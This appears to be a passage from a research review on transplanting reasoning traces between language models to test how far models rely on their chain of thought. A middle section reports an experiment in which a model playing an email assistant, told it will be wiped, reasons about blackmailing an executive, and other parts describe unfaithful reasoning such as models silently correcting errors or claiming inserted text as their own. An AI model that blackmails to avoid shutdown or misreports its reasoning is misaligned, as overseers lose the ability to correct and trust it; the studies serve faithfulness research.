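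The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the selection of questions is responsible, the DeepSeek model should become more resistant on randomly chosen questions, or on questions picked because a hint could sway Qwen3-1.7B; if distillation is, it should stay compliant. The author proposes these experiments but has not run them. The comparison includes only one model of each lineage, so any other difference between the two models could also be the cause. The traces were probably also closer to the DeepSeek model's own style.

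The study also had a parsing problem that is easy to miss when receivers come from different developers. The program that read the answers expected an option letter in brackets, but Qwen3-1.7B often put its answer in a mathematical box. The program discarded about 6% of the model's answers overall, and over half of them on three questions. When the author ran those three questions again, the boxed answers were correct 14 percentage points less often than the bracketed ones, so dropping them makes a receiver look more accurate than it is. It's worth reading a sample of each receiver's raw answers before trusting the counts.

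### Transfer within and across model families

*CoT-X* (2025) compares related and unrelated donors on a much larger scale. It uses 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams and eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, four from the DeepSeek-R1 family and four from the Qwen3 family. Each model served as both donor and receiver, which gives 64 pairs, including each model paired with itself. Transfer was consistently stronger within a family. It also worked between families, but better from DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3 than in the other direction.

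The results are reported as accuracy, which makes the difference between the two transplant directions hard to interpret. The Qwen3 models were much better at these questions. Qwen3-8B scored over 40 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1-7B, which was only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing on the Japanese version. If receivers simply adopted the donor's answer, Qwen3's more accurate traces should have produced better results than DeepSeek-R1's. They didn't, which suggests that the receivers' own knowledge mattered a lot or that the DeepSeek-R1 models made poor use of the traces.

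One can separate the effect of kinship from the effect of ability by combining the four kinds of pair. Let $A_{QD}$ be the average accuracy when Qwen3 models write the trace and DeepSeek-R1 models answer, and likewise for the others. The effect of kinship is then

$$A_{QQ} + A_{DD} - A_{QD} - A_{DQ}$$

If Qwen3 models are simply better receivers, $A_{QQ}$ and $A_{DQ}$ rise equally and the effect cancels out. The same is true if they are better donors. This is the same calculation as the interaction between a hint and its trace. Pairs from the same family did consistently better, which suggests that the result is positive. The result may understate how much sharing a family matters in general, because DeepSeek built its R1 models of these sizes on older Qwen models, so the two families are related.

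*CoT-X*, however, was designed to let a small model reuse a large model's reasoning with little compute, not to measure reliance. Qwen3-32B therefore first shortened every trace to between 64 and 1,024 tokens. A DeepSeek-R1 trace thus reached the receiver partly in Qwen3's wording, which may be why it suited the Qwen3 receivers. The shortening also favours text close to the conclusion. At 64 tokens, receivers averaged 52% with the shortened traces and 37% with the first 64 tokens of the originals. Much of this advantage could be answer leakage, because a summary built around the conclusion usually contains the answer, while the beginning of a trace seldom does.

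Two further findings suggest that kinship matters. Pal and colleagues found that two models given the same trace agreed more often if one of them had written it. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, Phi4-14B was the most resistant receiver, but it was fully susceptible to corrupted traces from Phi4-Reasoning, which Microsoft developed from the same base model. However, Phi4-Reasoning was also the most effective donor of corrupted traces overall, so its success with Phi4-14B may have had nothing to do with their relationship.

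### How much of a trace is specific to its author

If a trace mainly contains information about the question, it should be about equally useful whoever wrote it, but if it mainly reflects its author's habits, it should reveal much more about the author than about other models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this by having a judge, GPT-5-mini, predict how a model would answer a question about a Wikipedia passage. They measured how much the prediction improved when the judge also read the trace that a model had written for another question about the same passage. The trace was not transplanted into the answering model. The test covered 1,204 such pairs of questions and three answering models.

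Llama-3-8B's traces increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points when the judge predicted Llama-3-8B's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from signals specific to the model.

The specific part is probably even smaller than the difference of 5.8 points suggests, because the other two models were also harder to predict from their own traces. Mistral-7B's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 18.4 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 22.3, an average of 20.3. Llama-3-8B's traces were thus only about 2 points less useful for predicting these two models than the models' own traces were. (This comparison isn't perfect either, since Llama-3-8B may simply write more informative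 traces.)

Much of a trace's predictive value in this set-up is probably shared across the three models, because they all read the same passage. Information in the trace about what the passage does and doesn't mention helps to predict any competent reader's answer. In one published example, the judge had to predict a model's answer to a question about when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the trace, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Which model wrote the trace might matter more on questions that require recalled facts or long calculations, where models differ more in what they know.

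Changing the judge mattered as much as changing the model that wrote the traces. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain from the same Llama-3-8B traces for that model's own answers fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points.

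## Where to cut the trace and whether the model may go on reasoning

If a complete trace ends with "so the answer is 42", transplanting all of it may test only whether the receiving model copies the answer. It therefore matters how much of the trace the experimenter inserts, and whether the model must answer immediately after the inserted text or may reason further first.

### Forced answers and free continuation

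To force an answer, the experimenter closes the thinking section after the inserted text and writes the first words of the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every step of a model's own trace. To let the model keep reasoning, the experimenter leaves the thinking section open, and the receiver adds its own reasoning before it answers. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) uses this method, also on a model's own trace. In the work on hints, Macar and colleagues let the model continue, while Zaman and Srivastava had it answer at once, so their results are not directly comparable.

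Let $c'_{\le k}$ be the first $k$ parts of the donor trace. A forced answer comes from $p(a \mid q, c'_{\le k})$. Under free continuation, the receiver first writes some further reasoning $d$:

$$p_{\text{free}}(a \mid q, c'_{\le k}) = \sum_d p(d \mid q, c'_{\le k})\, p(a \mid q, c'_{\le k}, d)$$

The question can now influence the answer both directly and through $d$, because the receiver also conditions on the question while generating $d$. If the trace and the question support different answers, free continuation makes the receiver more likely to give the answer the question supports.

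Closing the thinking section doesn't guarantee that the receiver stops reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inspected 30 runs in which a 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly despite irrelevant text at the start of its thinking. In 9 of them, the model did the useful reasoning in its visible response, after the thinking section had ended. The same could happen when an experimenter tries to force an immediate answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) prevents this by opening an answer field and allowing the model to produce only one token. One token is enough for an option letter, but a long number may need several, so the experimenter should also check that the output contains only the answer.

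### Ten cuts through each trace

Cheng and colleagues compared the two modes in all twelve pairings of three donors with four weaker receivers. The donors were Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The receivers were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They used three tests. AIME is a mathematics competition in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro consists of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in each house and which phone they own.

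The researchers split each donor trace at sentence boundaries into ten parts of similar length. They gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. At each cut and in each mode, they sampled five answers and took the most common one. They also recorded the first cut at which the trace had explicitly stated the correct answer, which they call answer leakage.

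When receivers were given the whole trace, the average gap between their accuracy and the donors', across all pairs and both modes, was only 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Qwen3-0.6B solves only 15.6% of the AIME problems with its own reasoning, so it is unlikely to have checked most of the solutions it adopted.

The partial traces are more informative. The last three rows of this table cover runs in which the donor was right and the receiver was right at one or more cuts.

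| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' accuracy with their own traces | 70.0–84.4% | 75.6–83.2% | 79.6–96.0% |
| Receivers' accuracy with their own traces | 15.6–45.6% | 40.7–63.4% | 8.1–61.9% |
| Forced answer: first correct before leakage | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Free continuation: first correct before leakage | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |
| Parts of the answer already stated at that cut (forced / free) | – | – | 82.8% / 37.7% |

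### Copying the answer or continuing the reasoning

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the cut where the trace stated the answer. The four receivers' curves also nearly overlapped, although the receivers' own accuracies differ a lot. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the receivers were mostly extracting the answer from the text. This shows only that the receivers couldn't finish a long calculation without writing it down, and the earlier algebra may still have helped them.

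When the receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before leakage. In one example, the donor states the answer 70% of the way through its trace. The receivers forced to answer immediately all become correct at that point or later, while several of those allowed to continue become correct at various earlier cuts.

The 88.1% may include problems that a receiver can solve without the donor's trace. The researchers therefore also counted the cases in which the receiver failed without the trace and first succeeded before the answer appeared, and found 494. Some of these could be luck, since the receiver gets several further attempts at the later cuts, but luck is unlikely to explain so many.

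Another model sorted these 494 partial traces by the kind of help they gave. In 235, the help was mainly an approach, such as a way to set up the equations, and in 234 it was concrete progress in the calculation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is only approximate.

One of the partial traces that made concrete progress concerns triples of nonnegative integers with $a+b+c=300$ that also satisfy a longer equation. The GPT-OSS-20B trace reduces that equation to

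$$100(ab+bc+ca) - abc = 2{,}000{,}000$$

and the Llama receiver can go on from there. Together with the sum of 300, this is equivalent to $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c)=0$, so one of the numbers must be 100. Counting the triples gives 601. The trace has done the hard algebra without stating 601, and a receiver that gets there has used the reasoning.

### Receivers that already know the answer

On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before leakage, but this is weak evidence that the receivers used the partial reasoning. Their curves already differed before they were given any of the trace, and stayed in much the same order until near the end. Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to the receivers' own competence, meaning what they already know and how they choose between options. They give no such figure for free continuation because the trace's contribution is too hard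 to separate from that competence.

ZebraLogic is in between. The receivers gave 40.1% of their first correct forced answers before the trace had stated the complete solution, but on average it had already stated 82.8% of the solution's components. Each name or phone belongs to exactly one house, so once most of them are placed, the rest follow by elimination. With free continuation, the receivers needed only 37.7% of the components. That average may be too low, because Qwen3-1.7B solves 61.9% of the puzzles without the trace, and these would count as needing 0% if the average includes them.

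### Finding the leakage point

A program that searches for the answer 12 will mistake an unrelated "12" early in the trace for leakage. Cheng and colleagues detected leakage on AIME by searching for the correct integer standing alone, so they may have placed some leakage points too early, which would make the 94.5% too high and the 88.1% too low. The search can also miss leakage, because AIME often asks for $m+n$ when the result is a fraction $m/n$, and a trace that has reached 8/25 reveals the answer, 33, without writing it. For MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, Cheng and colleagues used a judge model, which agreed with their own reading in all 50 cases they checked on each test.

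Ten parts are also rather coarse. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, each part has about 1,000, which is enough to hold the last steps of the derivation as well as the answer. A receiver that finished the problem from those steps would look the same as one that copied the answer. It's better to add one cut just before the sentence that first states the answer and another just after it. If the receiver gives the answer only at the second cut, it probably copied it. If it gives the answer at the first, it either used the earlier reasoning or would have given the answer without the trace.

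The search should target the answer the trace leads to, which in most transplants is incorrect. It should also cover the whole trace, because reasoning models often state an answer and then check it for several paragraphs.

Results from traces cut before the answer appears and from traces cut after it belong in separate rows. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the first 20–80% of a stronger model's trace and let them continue. They used mathematics problems that the receiving model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The receiving models solved 26.7% of them on average, but 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer. Li and Goyal subtract the second figure from the first, which leaves 8.1 percentage points.

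That subtraction would be right if the receivers solved every problem whose answer they had seen. But Li and Goyal report that receivers often rejected a correct answer and then reasoned incorrectly. The true benefit of traces without the answer could therefore be larger than 8.1 points. Separate success rates for traces with and without the answer would settle this.

A single correct answer at an early cut can also be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues tested whether agreement between receivers could show that a partial trace was sufficient. On AIME, when all four receivers agreed for the first time, the trace had already stated the correct answer in 66.9% of cases. When they had to agree on the same answer at two cuts in a row, this rose to 91.7%. Counting a success only if it persists at the next cut would likewise make "first correct" a more reliable measure.

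### When the last step implies the answer

Pal and colleagues removed the sentences that state the answer, but this can still leave the receiver with only one easy last step, as in the stroke example. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) has models guess the final answer from a trace that stops before it, without showing them the problem. One of the worked examples in the prompt gives the cost of some tickets as 4 × 9 = $36 and breaks off at "Sam's change is 50 -", so the reader only has to subtract 36 to get 14.

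The same test is also useful for checking a transplant. The experimenter gives a separate model the shortened trace without the question and asks for the answer. If that model is usually right, the receiver could also have answered correctly without connecting the reasoning to its question. The experimenter can then cut the trace earlier until the separate model fails. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter needs to compare the separate model's accuracy with guessing, because a model that sees only the options will sometimes be right.

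An earlier cut may still reveal the direction of the solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, it could start with 4 × 7 or 4 × 9. Longer excerpts of reasoning helped to predict which solution came next, so Zhou and Li inserted only a short opening that didn't help to predict it, such as "Let me try: 4 *".

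For openings that a trained 3-billion-parameter model rarely chose by itself, this raised the share of runs with a valid solution of that kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. Part of the increase is automatic, because the opening commits the model to that kind of solution. But the model still had to find the rest of the solution. A few words can therefore greatly change the result under free continuation without giving away any of the answer.

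### The empty trace as a baseline

Some questions hardly need a trace. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model predicts the outcomes of future events. On 67% of the test questions, its answer without reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

An empty trace shows how often the receiver would give the donor's answer anyway, but it has to be run in the same mode as the transplant. Given an empty trace, the receiver answers with no reasoning if the answer is forced, and writes its own complete trace if it may continue freely. Suppose a receiver scores 5% with no reasoning, 46% with its own trace and 60% when it continues from half of a donor's trace. The donor's text adds 14 points, but would appear to add 55 if compared with the forced baseline.

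Forced answers at successive cuts can also make a model seem to have decided earlier than it did. *Drop the Act* (2026) puts the "commitment point" where a forced answer already comes out correct, and calls the steps after it performative. The paper distinguishes this from causal faithfulness, which is whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation. A correct forced answer at an early cut may be a guess that the model would have later checked or abandoned.

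Whether the model may go on reasoning also affects comparisons between donors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models increasingly long parts of a trace and uses their accuracy to judge how well the trace conveys the reasoning. If the weaker models had to answer at once, a donor that stated its answer early could score well even if its explanation was poor.

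### Repairing a bad trace

Free continuation gives the receiver a chance to notice that the inserted reasoning is wrong, but this chance is limited when the trace is complete. Yang and colleagues inserted whole traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had reached a wrong answer, and left the thinking section open. One example asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the correct answer is 3/56. The inserted trace expresses confidence in 1/9 and boxes it as the final answer. The receivers, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, lost much of their accuracy.

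The researchers then added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted text. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points for these traces and for complete traces about a slightly different question, but it was still only about half of what the receivers scored without any inserted text. After a boxed answer, the receiver is probably most likely to stop thinking, so letting it continue freely from a complete trace may differ little from forcing an answer. Cutting the trace before its conclusion gives the receiver a better chance to repair the reasoning.

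Receivers differ greatly in how well they do this. Li and Goyal took mathematics problems that models reliably solved and interrupted the models' reasoning with the beginning of a trace for another problem. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the problems, but the rate ranged from 29.3% for LIMO-32B to 98.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Recovery was worst when the inserted text came at the very start. It improved noticeably for most models when the researchers kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace, which usually restates the problem.

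A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the receiver ignored the trace, as GPT-4's corrections on GSM8K showed. Under free continuation, the text the receiver adds can help show whether it did. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has a judge model read the text after a planted error and label it "explicitly corrected" or "consistently followed". The judge's instructions define the second label as carrying on without recognising the discrepancy, so it also covers a model that silently returns to the original question. A third label for silent corrections would avoid counting these cases as following the error.

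## When the trace does not fit the question or the model

A transplanted trace may contradict the question, for example by calculating with 10 trays of rolls when the question mentions 6. It may refer to text that is no longer in the prompt, such as "the professor suggests B" when the receiver's prompt contains no professor. It may also be worded differently from the receiver's own reasoning, as when a model that usually writes its reasoning in fragments ("Okay, wait, let me check") gets another model's neatly numbered solution. Each of these mismatches can change the receiver's answer for reasons that have little to do with how it uses its own reasoning.

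### How a misfit changes the measured effect

Take the baker who fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 20. If the trace comes from a version with 10 trays and 30 rolls sold, the receiver could react in at least four ways:

| Receiver's reaction | Answer | Counts as lost accuracy | Counts as adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the conflict and recalculates | 28 | No | No |
| Blends both versions (80 rolls from the trace, minus the question's 20) | 60 | Yes | No |
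| Takes the trace as stating the real question | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Becomes confused and guesses | 34, say | Yes | No |

The indirect effect can be computed from accuracy or from the adoption rate. Both versions fall when the model corrects for the mismatch and rise when it takes the trace as a statement of the real question. Blending and confusion raise only the version computed from accuracy, so a large loss of accuracy with a low adoption rate suggests that the misfit itself caused much of the loss.

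A reference to missing text can also raise or lower the measured effect. If the trace mentions the professor's opinion, the hint reaches the receiver through the trace. This influence counts as part of the indirect effect because it passes through the text, but the receiver's answer may depend on the professor's authority rather than on the argument. If the receiver disregards the argument because the professor's remark is missing from the prompt, the effect will be smaller. The problem arises mainly when a hinted trace follows the plain question, because an unhinted trace after the hinted question only leaves out something that the prompt contains.

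Foreign wording should lower the effect if receivers give less weight to text they would not have written. The evidence for this is mixed.

### Traces about a slightly different question

Yang and colleagues tested how models respond to traces that contradict the question. They had OpenAI's o4-mini slightly modify 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming so that the answers changed, and they checked 50 of the modified questions by hand. Five DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote traces for the modified questions. The researchers placed these "misdirecting" traces in the models' thinking sections after the original questions and let the models continue.

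One original question gives the values of a degree-5 polynomial at the whole numbers from 2 to 7 and asks for its value at 8. The inserted trace instead finds the value of a degree-3 polynomial at 6 and boxes 1/15 as the answer.

In a separate test, the researchers showed models a question and a trace and asked whether the trace had solved that question or a different one. Most models could usually tell, and larger models did better. But when the complete traces were placed in a model's own thinking section, its accuracy on the question fell sharply. The researchers also inserted empty rambling, traces about unrelated questions and traces with mistakes. The largest drop across all these conditions was 92% of the original accuracy. A receiver can therefore follow a mismatched trace even if it could recognise the mismatch when asked.

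The researchers also read 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model had been given the first tenth of a trace about an unrelated question. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated problem. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check its steps, not which question it was answering. By contrast, in 16 of 30 successful runs it detected that it had been working on the wrong question. Adding an instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points. After these short unrelated openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

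These runs suggest that the trace often determines which question the receiver answers. The receiver may check later steps against the trace's opening restatement of the problem rather than against the prompt, which would also explain why Li and Goyal saw better recovery when they kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace. If so, a mismatched trace can produce a large indirect effect by changing the task, and such an effect is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on its own reasoning when the task is clear.

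The restatement probably isn't the whole explanation. The first tenth of a misdirecting trace, which would usually include the restatement, lowered accuracy less than the complete trace with its worked solution and boxed answer. Yang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers matched the modified question's answer.

### Ignoring a trace and rejecting it

If the receiver answers 28 to the baker question, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have read and rejected it, as GPT-4 did with altered GSM8K traces. The indirect effect is zero in both cases, but a receiver that rejects a trace might well have followed one it found nothing wrong with. A low indirect effect from a badly fitting trace is therefore weak evidence about whether the model relies on its own traces.

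Under free continuation, a remark such as "Wait, the question says 6 trays, not 10" shows that the receiver rejected the trace. If the receiver only writes "6 × 8 = 48", either explanation is possible.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* builds this distinction into its score. The experimenters inserted a false restatement of the answer options, such as one that moved every option to the next letter. A model counted as faithful if it openly corrected the restatement and kept its original answer, or if it followed the restatement and changed its answer to match. It counted as unfaithful if it seemed to accept the new lettering but kept its old answer.

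The way the insertion was introduced made a large difference to faithfulness. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model was faithful in 46% of cases when the shifted options appeared as an ordinary next step, and in 63% when they appeared as a second look at the options. The paper suggests that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue as before, but give more weight to new text that signals reconsideration.

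Silent corrections remain a problem for any such score. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls them restoration errors. It looked for them in models' own reasoning and found them only on questions the models had probably seen in training. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may treat an inserted error differently from one it made itself.

Experimenters also can't estimate the number of silent corrections from the number of open ones. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that conditions that made faithful recoveries from errors more common made unfaithful ones less common, and vice versa. So if an experimenter sees fewer open corrections after changing the traces, there may be more silent ones.

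Asking the receiver whether someone altered its reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that a bias towards "yes" distorts the answers, and observes models' unprompted reactions instead. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, allowed for this bias by altering only half of the traces, so a model that always said yes would score 50%. They tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Even with a warning that the trace might have changed, the models mostly scored only modestly above 50%, including when the whole trace came from another model. Without the warning, they scored at chance.

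The models were much better at finding irrelevant text. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had inserted one irrelevant step and asked where it was, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on MMLU-Pro. Their accuracy was in the low single digits for a paraphrased or deleted step. Models evidently detect foreign content far more reliably than foreign wording, at least when they have to report it.

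### On-policy and off-policy insertions

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy insertions. They call inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the reasoning so far, and off-policy if someone wrote it by hand or took it from another context.

In their main scenario, a model plays a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. To try to discourage blackmail, the researchers inserted single sentences into the model's reasoning, such as ones expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

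A judge model then compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 characters after it. It judged whether the reasoning continued as before (no effect), mentioned the inserted sentence but kept the same approach (acknowledgement), or changed approach (plan shift). The table gives the percentages for the blackmail scenario and for competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

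| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledgement | Blackmail: plan shift | MATH: no effect | MATH: acknowledgement | MATH: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 26.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 28.9 | 48.6 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 12.6 | 55.1 |

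In the blackmail scenario, the model kept its plan less than half as often after resampled (on-policy) sentences as after the others. When it kept its plan, it referred to the resampled sentence about two thirds of the time, but to another model's (off-policy) sentence only about a quarter of the time. So in those cases, it had usually rejected the resampled sentence but ignored the other model's.

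The gap between off-policy and resampled sentences was even wider in the models' final decisions. Off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models used blackmail, while resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can lead researchers to underestimate how much reasoning matters.

But the rates of plan shifts were nearly the same for all four sources, so the large difference in outcomes must come from something else. One reason may be that a plan shift need not lead away from blackmail. In a published example, the handwritten sentence is "But wait, is this really the right approach?", and the model responds by considering whether to tell others about the affair. Models may also return to their old plan after the 128-character window ends. That window holds only about 20 words, so a rejection two sentences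 later would count as no effect.

On MATH, the pattern is partly reversed. Resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect, and handwritten ones the least likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Models may also write phrases such as "let me check that" out of habit in mathematics, so inserting an on-policy sentence like this might change little. However, resampled sentences scored highest on a separate 0–5 scale of local effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. It is therefore unclear which kind of insertion had more influence on MATH, and on-policy text may not always have the larger effect.

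### Foreign wording or foreign content

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of off-policy text to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites sentences it treats as "not me" or "not relevant". Their figures favour "not relevant". Sentences the same model had written in other contexts matched its style, but they were about as likely to have no effect as another model's sentences, both in the blackmail scenario and on MATH. They lacked a connection to the preceding thought. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while "But I'm not sure" from another run may have nothing to refer to.

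In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which each model's choice was stable. They then inserted the beginning of some reasoning for the option the model had not chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In about a quarter of all cases, it moved away but afterwards said that the inserted text was its own.

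When another model had rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models recognised it as foreign much more often, but this had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Whether the reasoning opposed the model's usual preference mattered far more, which is partly to be expected because a model needs no extra reason to pick its usual option. The researchers also couldn't write into the closed models' real thinking sections, so they put the reasoning in the visible reply, between imitation thinking tags. The results still suggest that the style of inserted reasoning mainly affects what a model says about it, while the content mainly affects whether the model follows it.

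*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* also found only small differences between receivers' own traces and those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in the experiment with restated options. For example, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 61% on GPQA with its own traces and 58% with the others. But most of the receivers had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its traces were not very different from their own. A donor with a very different style might make a larger difference.

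In another part of that study, the experimenters replaced a trace's conclusion with either a bare claim that another option was correct or an argument for that option, then forced an immediate answer. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model followed the bare claim in 77% of cases and the argument in 39%. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the bare claim in 40% and the argument in 63%. Changing the conclusion without an argument therefore lowers the measured effect for some models and raises it for others, so it is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes.

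### Reducing the misfit

One remedy is to sample the receiving model on the unaltered question until it reaches a different answer without help. The resulting trace is in the model's own words, addresses the right question and refers to nothing outside the prompt. If the answer is wrong, the trace must still contain a mistake, but one the model could plausibly make.

The main drawback is the computation required. If the receiver reaches a particular wrong answer in 1% of its runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The experimenters sampled 32 answers to each question in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, from five versions of a model. All five versions gave at least one right and one wrong answer on only 131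 of the questions. For each of these questions, the experimenters cut one wrong answer at nine points and sampled 32 continuations from each point, for a total of 37,728 continuations per version.

Sampling also restricts the experiment to questions the receiver is unsure about, where adoption tends to be higher, as it was for Qwen3-1.7B. The result may therefore not hold for questions the receiver reliably gets right.

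Another remedy is to change the question less. In the polynomial example, o4-mini changed both the degree and the point at which to evaluate the polynomial. Asking for the original polynomial's value at 9 instead of 8 would have kept most of the algebra relevant. But the result would be harder to interpret, because the receiver could use the algebra and then work out the value at 8. The adoption rate and the loss of accuracy would then both be zero, even though the receiver had relied heavily on the trace. Comparing its accuracy with and without the trace would show whether the algebra had helped.

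Small changes are also easier to overlook. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* found that models recover more easily from larger errors. A smaller change should therefore lead to fewer corrections, but some of the additional receivers that adopt the trace may not have compared it carefully with the question.

With an open-weight receiver, the experimenter can also measure how probable the receiver finds the trace. For a trace $c'$ of $n$ tokens after the question $q$, the average log-probability per token is

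$$\ell(c' \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(c'_t \mid q, c'_{<t})$$

Comparing this average with that of the receiver's own traces shows how unusual the transplanted text is. If the trace comes from an altered question $q'$, the experimenter can also compute $\ell(c' \mid q') - \ell(c' \mid q)$. Wording unfamiliar to the model lowers both terms by a similar amount, so the difference mainly reflects the conflict between the trace and $q$. Each pair of question and trace requires one pass through the model and no sampling.

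The average log probability of a trace's tokens can hide a serious contradiction. Suppose a trace has 400 tokens, and one wrong number has a probability of 0.0001 where the right one would have had 0.9. This lowers the average by only about 0.02, so the experimenter should also look at the least probable tokens.

Probability is also an imperfect measure of fit. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write insertions while it could see the log-probabilities, and these sentences still had weaker effects than resampled ones. An experimenter who discards every improbable trace also tends to keep traces that lead to answers the receiver already favours. This raises the adoption rate in the same way as choosing questions on which the receiver is unsure.

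## Controls, and what following a foreign trace shows

Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost at $3 each, and the transplanted trace works out the price of 15 pens, $45. The experimenter runs the receiver 100 times with each of three traces, leaving the thinking section open. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Trace | Runs ending in 36 | Runs ending in 45 | Runs ending in another answer |
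|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver's own | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated, of equal length | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| About 15 pens | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The accuracy loss is 95 − 40 = 55 percentage points, so the trace about 15 pens made the receiver worse at the question. The loss doesn't show why, because it counts 45 the same as any other wrong answer. The unrelated trace lowers accuracy by 95 − 85 = 10 points although it contains nothing about pens, so about 10 points of the loss may come from disruption alone. The adoption rate is 50%. The receiver never answered 45 with the other two traces, so the 50 runs in which it did are good evidence that it used the content of the trace.

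Subtracting the disruption from the loss leaves 45 points, which only roughly measures the effect of the trace's content, because a run that ends in the answer 45 can't also end in a confused answer. Of the 50 runs that did not adopt 45, 10 (20%) gave another wrong answer, compared with 15% after the unrelated trace. The adoption rate doesn't require this subtraction, only a check of how often runs answer 45 without that trace.

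A hundred runs are enough to establish the large effects but not to measure the disruption precisely, since its 95% confidence interval spans about 2 to 18 points. The runs also all use the same question, and a real experiment would need many questions to support a general claim about the receiver.

### Five controls

1. A fresh own trace. The receiver writes a new trace for the unaltered question, and the experimenter inserts it in the same way as the foreign one. This rules out faults in the insertion, such as a misplaced thinking tag, and shows how much answers vary by chance. If own traces lead to 36 in 95% of runs, two of them will lead to different answers almost 10% of the time.
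2. A paraphrase of the own trace. Another model rewrites it and keeps the content. If the answers stay the same, unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the effect of the transplant.
3. An unrelated trace of equal length. This rules out disruption by any long foreign text.
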